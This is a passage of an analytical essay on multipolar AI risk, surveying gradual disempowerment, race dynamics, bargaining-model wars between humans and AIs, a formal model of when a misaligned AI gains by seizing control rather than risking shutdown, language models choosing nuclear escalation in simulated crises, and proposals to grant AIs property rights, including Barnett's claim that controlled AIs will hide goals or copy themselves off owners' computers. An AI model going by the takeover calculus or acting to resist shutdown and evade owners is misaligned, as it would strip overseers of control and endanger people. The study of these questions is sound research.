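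Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about words. Christiano saw it as a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants, and Critch was willing to call such an AI misaligned. But they still disagreed about what researchers should do. Christiano thought the best way to prevent such a disaster was to make each AI serve its owner better, while Critch thought additional researchers would do more good by helping companies and states make agreements.

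Another commenter supported Christiano, arguing that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn those governments that unrestrained competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders, and the governments would have a strong reason to act. The commenter admitted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway. Critch guessed that such a race had at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction this century, and that there was at most about a 3 percent chance of a single power taking over the world.

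Christiano's objection seems right about extinction. It is hard to see how shareholders could suffocate while companies acting faithfully for them owned most of the world. But that faithfulness protects only people with shares. A warehouse worker who loses his job and owns nothing gets no benefit from an AI that is loyal to the warehouse's owner. He needs help from the government or from the rich, and might live comfortably on it without any say in what happens. Most people could therefore lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if every company's AI were aligned with its shareholders.

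### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes matters worse, and that they give little attention to feedback that might slow or reverse the process. People act on what they believe is coming. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money at once. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could lead to bans before any AI is able to do so. A prediction that humans will lose power could therefore help prevent that loss. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology.

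Jedlička expects conflict because new machines have often provoked it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Other people will depend on AI for income or even company, and may defend it. The main political struggle could then be between these two groups of humans. Jedlička also expects the pace to differ between regions, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over its economy.

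Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and suggest that AI could help a state suppress revolts. But Jedlička has a good point about timing, because serious conflict could break out long before any state had AI that could do this.

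His examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. The Hollywood writers did win limits on how studios can use AI, but the studios still needed writers. Differences between regions might not help either. In Critch's third version, those differences force the stricter countries to give way. To hold out, a cautious bloc would have to be large enough to set conditions for companies that wanted to sell there.

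Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. The social mechanisms he lists make a smooth decline less likely, but we can't tell from them whether unrest would interrupt it soon enough.

Strikes and tax revolts work best while companies and governments still need people, but that is also when the loss of influence is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If these figures rose quickly, workers and voters would know they were losing bargaining power while they still had some left.

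## The view that many rival powers make war more likely

Rivals may also go to war. The automated companies in Critch's story divided the planet among themselves to avoid fighting over it, but states or AIs with armies might not be so careful. On this view, several strong actors are more dangerous than one, because a single power has no rival to race against or attack preemptively.

### Racing

The danger begins before anyone fires a shot. Suppose two states are each building an AI that would give its owner the upper hand for decades, and each can either test its system carefully or hurry. A careful system has a 5 percent chance of escaping control and ruining both states, and a hurried one has a 20 percent chance. If both states do the same thing, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it finishes first nine times out of ten. When winning is worth 1 and anything else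 is worth nothing, a state can expect the following:

| | Its rival tests | Its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| **It hurries** | 0.72 | 0.4 |

Each state does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry, and the chance of ruin rises from 5 to 20 percent, though each would have preferred that both test.

Whether a state hurries depends heavily on how much it minds losing. Suppose each state valued a rival's victory at 0.8 instead of zero. If its rival tested, a state would get about 0.86 by testing and 0.80 by hurrying, so it would hurry only if it expected its rival to hurry. Two such states could avoid this by reassuring each other that they would test, but with ten states, a single one that nobody trusted might be enough to make the others hurry.

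### Why rational powers fight at all

War is puzzling because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. They could avoid that damage by agreeing to divide the prize as a war probably would. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used what is now called the bargaining model of war to explain why they sometimes fight instead.

Two sides, A and B, both want a prize worth 1, such as an oil field. If they fight, A wins the prize with probability *p*, B wins it otherwise, and fighting costs each side *c*. A therefore expects *p − c* from a war and accepts any deal that gives it more. B expects *1 − p − c*, so it accepts any deal that leaves A with less than *p + c*. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between *p − c* and *p + c* to war. If A would win with probability 0.7 and fighting costs each side 0.1, they can settle on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8.

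A deal can fail because of private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or determination that the other does not. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.7, but B puts A's chance at 0.4. A won't take less than 0.6 and B won't offer more than 0.5, so they fight. They fight whenever A's estimate of its own chance is higher than B's by more than *2c*. Talking may not help, because a weak side also gains by claiming to be strong. A strong side may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, a state that had secretly broken into its rival's missile network could not prove this without prompting the rival to fix the network.

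Two sides that agree about their strength can still face a commitment problem. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and that each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. A expects 0.6 if it fights now. If it waits, B will never need to give it more than 0.4, so A attacks. Both would do better if B could give A 0.65 permanently, because B would keep 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war. But B cannot bind itself to keep giving A that share once B is the stronger side, and A knows this.

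The example leaves out what A gains while it waits. If the field yields a third of its oil before the balance shifts, B could let A have all of that third. A would then get 1/3 plus at most 0.4 of the remaining two-thirds, or 0.6 in total, the same as it gets from war. A slow shift in power thus leaves time to compensate the declining side, which a sudden shift may not.

### Humans against AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly equals ours. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because they would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants.

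Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chances in a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one that could serve as a guide. Weapons would also affect the two sides differently, since a plague would not harm a computer. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, in which case they will put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent and see nothing to negotiate.

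Power would also shift quickly. Models improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs that help design better AIs could speed this up. Humans would then have a reason to attack AIs while they still could. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb there.

The most obvious compromises between humans and AIs would change the balance of power. If humans allowed AIs to improve themselves a little, the AIs would be somewhat stronger the next time the two sides bargained, and if the AIs accepted an off switch, they would be much weaker. Each side would give up some of the power it needs to enforce the rest of the deal.

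If war did come, the two sides might find it hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side's payoff is 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side is better off holding back as long as it expects the other to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form these expectations around focal points, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks focal points usually require some symmetry. A state may spare its enemy's cities because it has cities of its own, but AIs may have no cities or civilians. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so that people could not bomb them without killing the people nearby.

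Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. He also wants humans to measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and let AIs take part in democratic politics. Finally, he proposes giving each AI a strong national identity so that AIs don't form their own government. National identities might prevent a war between humans and AIs, but they would also give each state loyal AIs to use against other states.

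Most of this argument would also apply to a single AI facing a united humanity, so it doesn't show that more powers mean more wars. But divisions among humans could increase the danger. Today a preventive war against AI would mostly consist of switching off computers, which would do little harm compared with a real war. However, a state that switched off its own would fall behind the states that didn't, so each may wait until its AIs are much harder to stop.

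### When an AI would rather fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a misaligned AI would do better by seizing control than by cooperating. The AI earns a reward *r* in each period while it is running. Humans shut it down with probability *q* in each period unless it takes over. It values a reward in the next period at a fraction *γ* of the same reward now, so an AI with *γ* close to 1 is patient. If it always cooperates, it can expect

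*V(cooperate) = r / (1 − γ(1 − q))*

If it attacks at once, it pays a one-time cost *C* and is then safe forever:

*V(attack) = −C + γr / (1 − γ)*

The AI attacks if the second value is greater. With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward and a takeover without losses is worth 99. The AI would therefore attack if its losses from doing so were no more than about 49 periods of reward. With *γ* at 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, that limit falls below 4 periods. With *γ* at 0.5, the AI would not attack even if takeover involved no losses and the chance of shutdown in each period were 50 percent.

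Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If they know the AI would gain by attacking, they should shut it down first. If the AI expects this, it has even more reason to attack. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by attacking and humans know it. An AI with harmless goals could therefore end up in a conflict if humans misjudged it.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an AI instead got nothing after a failed attempt, even a free attack in the first example would need about a 51 percent chance of success to be worth trying. The model also leaves out bargaining. If humans could promise never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100 periods of reward to it, slightly more than a free takeover. But the AI might not believe them, and if they kept the promise, they could not stop an AI that turned out to be dangerous in some other way.

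Saklakov also conjectures that if even one of several AIs has nothing to lose by seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system and draw the others into the conflict. The paper doesn't prove this or offer a model with several AIs. Rivals could make an attack more or less likely. If they raised an AI's risk of destruction from 1 to 5 percent per period, an attack whose only downside was possible failure would be worth trying with only a 17 percent chance of success. But they might also resist the attack and push its chance of success below 17 percent. The conjecture could therefore be false if the other AIs reliably unite against an attacker.

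### AIs against AIs

AIs might have more trouble than states do with shifts in power, unless the AIs learn to inspect one another's code. A state usually needs years to build a new fleet, and its rivals can watch the work. An AI might become much stronger when a single training run ends, and a rival that saw this coming would have only a few weeks to decide whether to attack.

Twenty AIs form 190 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war would be 17 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if there were only two AIs. But the chances are probably not independent. Two AIs that fight each other grow weaker relative to the other eighteen, which gives both a reason to stay at peace. Alliances can have the opposite effect by turning one quarrel into a war among all twenty.

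A war between AIs could kill humans who had no part in the quarrel. The AIs might well settle on focal points, meaning limits on the fighting that each side expects the other to keep, but these would probably protect things both sides depend on, such as chip factories and power stations. Neither side would need to protect farmland or clean air for its own survival. A disease that spreads out of control would threaten both sides in a human war, but AIs might fear it only because it could kill the people who still worked for them.

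### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated wars, but nobody has observed an AI deciding whether to start a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

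On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
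|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model ever picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

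GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of its games when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without one. This fits the idea that a side attacks when waiting will only make things worse for it. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, models argued in every game for acting before the balance shifted. But in one of these scenarios, the model playing the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may partly have been repeating what they had read.

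Copies of the same model also fought each other, so identical weights evidently do not guarantee peace between AIs with opposing roles. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh.

We can learn little from these results about how likely a real war is. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the models may have had little to gain from a settlement that suited both sides. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be completely separated from that of the rest of the story. The tournament also had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Each game had only two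 powers, so we can't tell whether a third would have calmed the others or made the conflict worse.

### Whether nuclear peace is a good precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them at the height of the Cold War, but they never fought each other directly. One reason, according to the bargaining model, is that many more settlements are better than fighting when war is very costly. In the example of A's decline, if war had cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would have expected 0.4 from attacking at once and could have received up to 0.6 by waiting.

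Nuclear weapons have not always prevented war between the countries that have them. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, though they kept the war small. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Luck probably helped keep the peace. The Cold War also had only two dominant powers, so it is weaker evidence about a world with twenty.

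Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects to be able to hit back after an attack. AI might weaken deterrence by finding hidden submarines or disabling missiles before launch. It might also strengthen deterrence in some cases, because an AI with copies on every continent would be hard to destroy in a single strike, so a rival would have to expect retaliation. But such an AI might be less afraid of war than a human government whose members could all die in one.

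### The danger of trying to be the only power

Trying to end the rivalry by putting one country far ahead of the others could itself start a war. A state whose rival is about to become unbeatable will soon have no chance of winning. Suppose that its chance today is 25 percent and that war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, on a scale where everything at stake is worth 1. The state expects 0.15 from attacking now and at most 0.1 from waiting, so it attacks even though it will probably lose. Duettmann had this danger in mind when she warned that nuclear rivals might strike a single dominant AI project.

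The leading state could try to prevent an attack by promising to share the benefits of its AI, but the other states would have to trust it to keep the promise when they could no longer enforce it. It could also work in secret, although a rival that discovered the project late might panic. States could avoid the race by forming a single power by treaty, but they would still have to agree on who controlled it.

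A single power would not necessarily be peaceful either. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars. A world government with obedient robot soldiers might be able to prevent them, but its subjects would then have no protection against the government itself. The case against many powers therefore gives good reason to fear races and sudden shifts in power, but little reason for any one country to try to win the race.

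### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have begun to discuss some of these risks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round of talks was due in November.

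Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest that the two governments might use the channel if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, or if an accidental cyberattack shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A warning could prevent the kind of confusion in Payne's games, where a player could not tell an opponent's accident from an attack. But a government could also call a deliberate attack an accident, so the channel will help only if each side can check what the other tells it.

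President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. A rule that a human must decide is simple and applies equally to both sides, so it could become a focal point. But compliance would be hard to verify, because neither country can see whether the other's officers consider an AI's recommendation or just approve it in seconds.

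Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. But if Chinese leaders concluded the restrictions would leave them permanently behind, they would have more reason to act early. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes cooperation harder but also gives China a reason to wait.

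## The view that trade and property law can keep the peace

Strangers usually buy what they want from one another instead of fighting over it. A baker needn't like her customers or share their politics, as long as they pay and she can sue them if they don't. On this view, humans could live with misaligned AIs on the same terms. The AIs would earn money, own property and settle disputes in court, and they would lose more from a war than they would gain.

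In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so he should care more about whether his new neighbours respect his property than about what they want. Hanson argued that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, even a modest income would buy humans a comfortable place in a very rich world. The Foresight Institute reposted this passage with approval in *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*.

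The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a different ideal, AIs that provably have benign values and provably pass them on to the AIs they build. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thought it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. A reader pointed out that property is only a social and political convention. The savings of a pensioner who moves abroad are safe only while his new country upholds it, and he can do little if the country stops.

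### Giving AIs something to lose

Matthew Barnett wants humans to start building such a legal order early. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Their owners will be able to retrain them or switch them off at any moment, so these AIs will have good reason to hide their goals or copy themselves to computers their owners don't control. If they could own property and sign contracts, they could pursue their goals openly. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs. He thinks little would be lost under this policy if AIs turned out to be aligned, because they could give their earnings to the people they cared about.

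A commenter compared this to handing money to burglars so they no longer have to sneak around at night. Whatever the law forbids, he argued, some AI will want to do it and will look for a way to avoid detection. He imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett replied that crime depends on incentives and that the law can make honest trade the better choice for most AIs, including one that only wants paperclips.

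If the AI in the commenter's example loses everything when caught, it would still release the disease, because its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. It would hold back if the chance of getting caught were above 50 percent. An AI that owns nothing and expects deletion anyway would hold back only if it were sure to fail. Property therefore makes some crimes unattractive, but in this case the police would still have to catch at least half of the criminals, and a disease may be hard to trace.

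The commenter also doubted that bargaining would help. An AI and its potential victims might both prefer a deal to a pandemic, but the deal would be extortion, and another AI could make the same threat minutes later.

### One large fight or many small trades

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein worked out the most detailed version of the case. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the law as it stands, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company will want to replace an AI that only partly shares its goals, and the law will help it do so. The AI will want to prevent this. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are only illustrative:

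| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, though both could have had 3,000.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that under this right, humans can still make AIs work for them but must treat them better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer making it work to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But this peace is fragile. It requires the AI to get more than 1,000 and humans to keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If the prize for attacking a side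 that doesn't fight back were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also suspect that humans would take back a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A peace treaty between humans and AIs would be worthless as a contract, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for time on a company's computers, and it could sue if the company didn't provide it.

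Suppose each side gains 3 from every such bargain. One bargain is a poor reason to give up a chance at 5,000, but the two sides can go on trading, whereas a war ends the trade. After 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001. If they expect to trade at least that often, the table becomes:

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

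Trading is now the best reply to a side that trades.

The model leaves out the possibility that trade may end for other reasons. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later gains less than earlier ones, they would generally just need more bargains. That isn't quite right, because the total may never reach 5,000. If each bargain has a chance *e* of being the last, a side that keeps trading can expect to earn

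*V = 3 / e*,

which exceeds 5,000 only if *e* is below 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,667. An AI that traded with humans every day would attack if it thought that the trade had more than about a 20 percent chance of ending within a year. If it traded once a week, 3 percent would be enough. The numbers are as arbitrary as the payoffs behind them, but they suggest that it matters a great deal how long an AI expects humans to be worth trading with.

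Attacking also remains the best reply to a side that attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If a side believes the other will attack with probability *p*, it does better to trade only when

*V > 5,000 + 1,000 · p / (1 − p)*

With *p* at 50 percent, trade must be worth more than 6,000, and with *p* at 99 percent, more than 104,000. So a side that is almost sure of an attack will strike first unless trade is very valuable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for nothing. Humans would be giving up that free labor, which would make the grant a more believable sign of good faith than a promise.

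Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers. The people in these studies also had something to sell, and nobody expected them to lose it.

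The model has only two players, humans and AIs, which is a serious limitation in a world of many powers. If twenty AIs traded with humans and one of them attacked, it might keep most of what it seized, while all twenty would lose their human customers. The attacker would then have less reason to hold back than in the model, but the other nineteen would have a reason to stop it.

### What humans could earn

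All this depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect resources such as land to pass to new owners and human skills to fall behind eventually, so their long-run argument relies on comparative advantage. A person or country has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others by doing it, even if others do it better.

They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

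An AI doesn't run short of hours in this way, because it can copy itself. It may run short of chips. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $100 to an AI that uses it for research, and that replacing some cables takes a technician an hour but takes the AI 18 seconds of chip time to direct a robot. Leaving aside the cost of the robot, the job costs the AI $0.50. If the technician will do it for $0.40, both gain from the trade. At $0.60, the AI does it itself. The highest wage an AI will pay for an hour of human work is

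*w = v · h*,

where *v* is the value of an hour on a chip and *h* is the number of chip hours the AI would need for the same work. Here *w* is $0.50, and someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could earn at most $1,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade may become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because their time on chips will be worth more. If *v* doubles, the highest wage rises to $1. But a more capable AI may also learn to replace the cables in 9 seconds, which would bring the highest wage back to $0.50. And if factories produce chips faster than AIs find valuable uses for them, *v* falls. Under the right conditions, comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but the wages could still be too low to live on. AI might also make food and housing so cheap that $1,000 a year would be enough to live on, unless AIs competed for the same land.

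Human labour can lose all its value if it uses up a resource that AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein give energy as an example. A human body uses about 100 watts even when asleep, and growing its food takes much more. If an AI was short of electricity and could do a technician's work with less energy than he needs, it would gain nothing by keeping him alive. They say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power plants and let humans starve.

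The argument also fails for an AI so strong that it could win a war with almost no losses. Granting AIs rights might even help one become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons, or to improve themselves without human supervision. They would also deny AIs the right to reproduce freely or to keep their capabilities private. They also suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that attacking would not get an AI what it most wanted. Such a system might deter an attack, but a false alarm would be very expensive.

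Even where trade in labour continues, it protects labourers better than owners. At a wage of $0.40, the AI saves $200 a year by employing the technician full time. If he also owns land that would earn the AI $10,000 a year, killing him and taking the land would gain the AI $10,000 a year and lose it $200, so it would need some reason other than the value of his labour to leave his land alone.

### The fear of being next

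Guive Assadi offers such a reason in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property even if humans did no useful work, because an AI that robbed humans would endanger its own property.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything that Alaskans own, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution to make this legal, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. He thinks sympathy for Alaskans is part of the reason, but the main reason is that people in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next, and nobody would build a factory that the other states might vote to take. He compares this to Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned grain. In an interview, he said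 industrial output fell by 80 percent and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. A world war and a civil war also contributed, so we can't tell how much of the collapse came from the confiscations.

Assadi sees property as a focal point. Each AI expects the others to respect the existing titles, and if those titles were thrown out, the AIs would have to agree on new ones. He doesn't think this depends on human feelings, because hunter-gatherers have had little private property. Successful hunters had to share their meat, and those who refused faced ridicule, exile and sometimes murder. But this example also weakens his case a little, because it shows that groups can settle on other rules and live by them for a very long time.

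Assadi would give rights only to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations, and he thinks current models lack such goals. He also expects that giving AIs the right to demand wages would improve alignment, because a company could then recover its costs only by training an AI that wanted to pay it back. But the company might stop worrying about the AI's other goals once the money arrived.

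Daniel Filan, in *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, objected that AIs could take property only from those who don't do useful work. A productive AI would then have no reason to think its own property would be taken next. Assadi answered that every AI may become obsolete when better ones appear. If it has savings by then, it will be in the same position as the humans, and it won't want a rule that lets the strong take everything from the useless. Filan suggested that AIs, unlike humans, might keep upgrading themselves to stay useful. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought this would be much harder, since engineers can inspect and alter an AI's network far more easily than a brain.

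A simple model shows how large the fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of everything, and the AIs consider taking it and dividing it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. An AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − *h*). If the robbery also raised its own chance of losing everything later by *d*, it would gain on average as long as

*(1 − d) / (1 − h) > 1*, that is, *d < h*.

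If humans own 1 percent of the world, AIs leave them alone as long as robbing them would add more than one percentage point to each AI's risk. If humans own 90 percent, robbing them would have to add more than 90 points. Assadi's argument is therefore much stronger when humans own little than when they own nearly everything. The most dangerous time would be soon after AIs became able to take human property, before they had earned much of their own. The model ignores losses from fighting, which would make AIs more cautious.

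### Where Assadi's argument breaks down

Assadi names three arrangements that AIs might prefer to the present system of property. In one, a single AI owns everything. An AI that can defeat all rivals has nobody to fear and no economy to protect. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AIs will improve their own software so fast that this happens. He measures the process by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. He thinks *r* may have been above 1 in recent years, but expects it to be lower when AIs have to work with a fixed stock of chips and produce all their own data. He admits that his estimates of *r* come from very noisy data, so the 5 to 10 percent is largely a personal judgement.

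AIs might also keep property only for those who are exceptionally good at coordinating. If they could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that they will, because even rational parties hide their strength and can't always bind themselves to a promise. He points out that an ice cream seller on a beach is far less organised than Amazon but doesn't fear that Amazon will seize his cart. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the seller would be protected by police whom Amazon doesn't control.

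The remaining possibility is that AIs respect only the property of other AIs. The line between AIs and humans would be easy to see and remember, as a focal point should be. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that AIs who have worked for years in organisations alongside humans may not think of themselves as one side. He believes that denying AIs rights would make the line sharper. In 1804, for example, after the Haitian revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti, and Assadi fears that AIs who rebelled as slaves would likewise not distinguish between good and bad owners.

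### The hen and the mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs would respect each other's property but not humans'. In their example, a farmer can rob his hen without alarming his neighbours. They add in If Anyone Builds It that people never recognised dodos as owning anything, and that until fairly recently many did not respect the property of humans from other cultures. So two AIs could trust each other completely and still take everything humans own.

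Assadi accepts that his argument holds only while AIs have to judge one another by their behaviour. If they could also inspect one another's minds, they would have no reason to fear being robbed next, because each could see whether an AI that had robbed humans would rob another AI.

Many AIs would have bought their property from humans, whereas no farmer bought his land from a hen. AIs would also hold shares in the same companies as humans and deposits in the same banks. If human titles became worthless, an AI might have trouble proving that it owned what a human had sold it. But AIs could avoid this by declaring that every AI keeps what it owns today and every human loses what they own. Governments have abolished one kind of property without destroying the rest. When the United States ended slavery in 1865, Southern planters lost much of their wealth without compensation but kept the legal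 right to own land and cattle. The "property" in that case was people, and abolition was just, but lenders and landowners elsewhere did not conclude that all ownership had ended.

They use the city where mice legally own most of the property to argue that such an arrangement can't last. As the model above suggests, the temptation to rob the weak is greatest when they own nearly everything. The mice also couldn't tell whether the humans who managed their property were cheating them. Such cheating may be a bigger danger for humans than open robbery. An AI that managed a family's investments could charge slightly too much every year and win every lawsuit about it. The family would be poor within a few decades, though nobody had challenged its right to own things. Other AIs might not see this as a threat to property, since they could check their own accounts.

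Still, people who can't manage their property don't always lose it. Small children inherit fortunes, and old people with dementia own houses. Courts protect them from dishonest guardians, though not always successfully. But human judges were once children, expect to grow old, and have relatives in the same position. An AI judge would never have been human or expect to become one.

### Three conquests

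Assadi argues that stronger societies have usually taken less from weaker ones than people think. He says the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The United States took far more from the Cherokee, but he considers this a mistake, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. He thinks the colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case of conquerors benefiting from taking everything, and says the settlers there had no authorities to negotiate with.

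The historian Patrick Wolfe explained such differences another way. Some colonisers lived off the labour of the people they ruled, while others wanted the land itself and had little use for the people on it. British rule in India was mostly of the first kind. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived among nearly 300 million Indians, and British rule depended on Indian farmers, clerks and soldiers. The British also had reason to fear resistance. They annexed the kingdom of Awadh in 1856, faced a huge rebellion the next year, and then promised to respect the remaining princes. India is therefore decent evidence that people who are useful and can fight back keep some of their property, but it is little evidence about owners who are neither useful nor able to fight back.

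Keeping legal title to property may also be worth less than it seems. When the East India Company fixed Bengal's land tax in 1793, it claimed about nine-tenths of the rents that landlords were expected to collect. The landlords remained the legal owners, but the Company could auction their estates if they fell behind on the tax.

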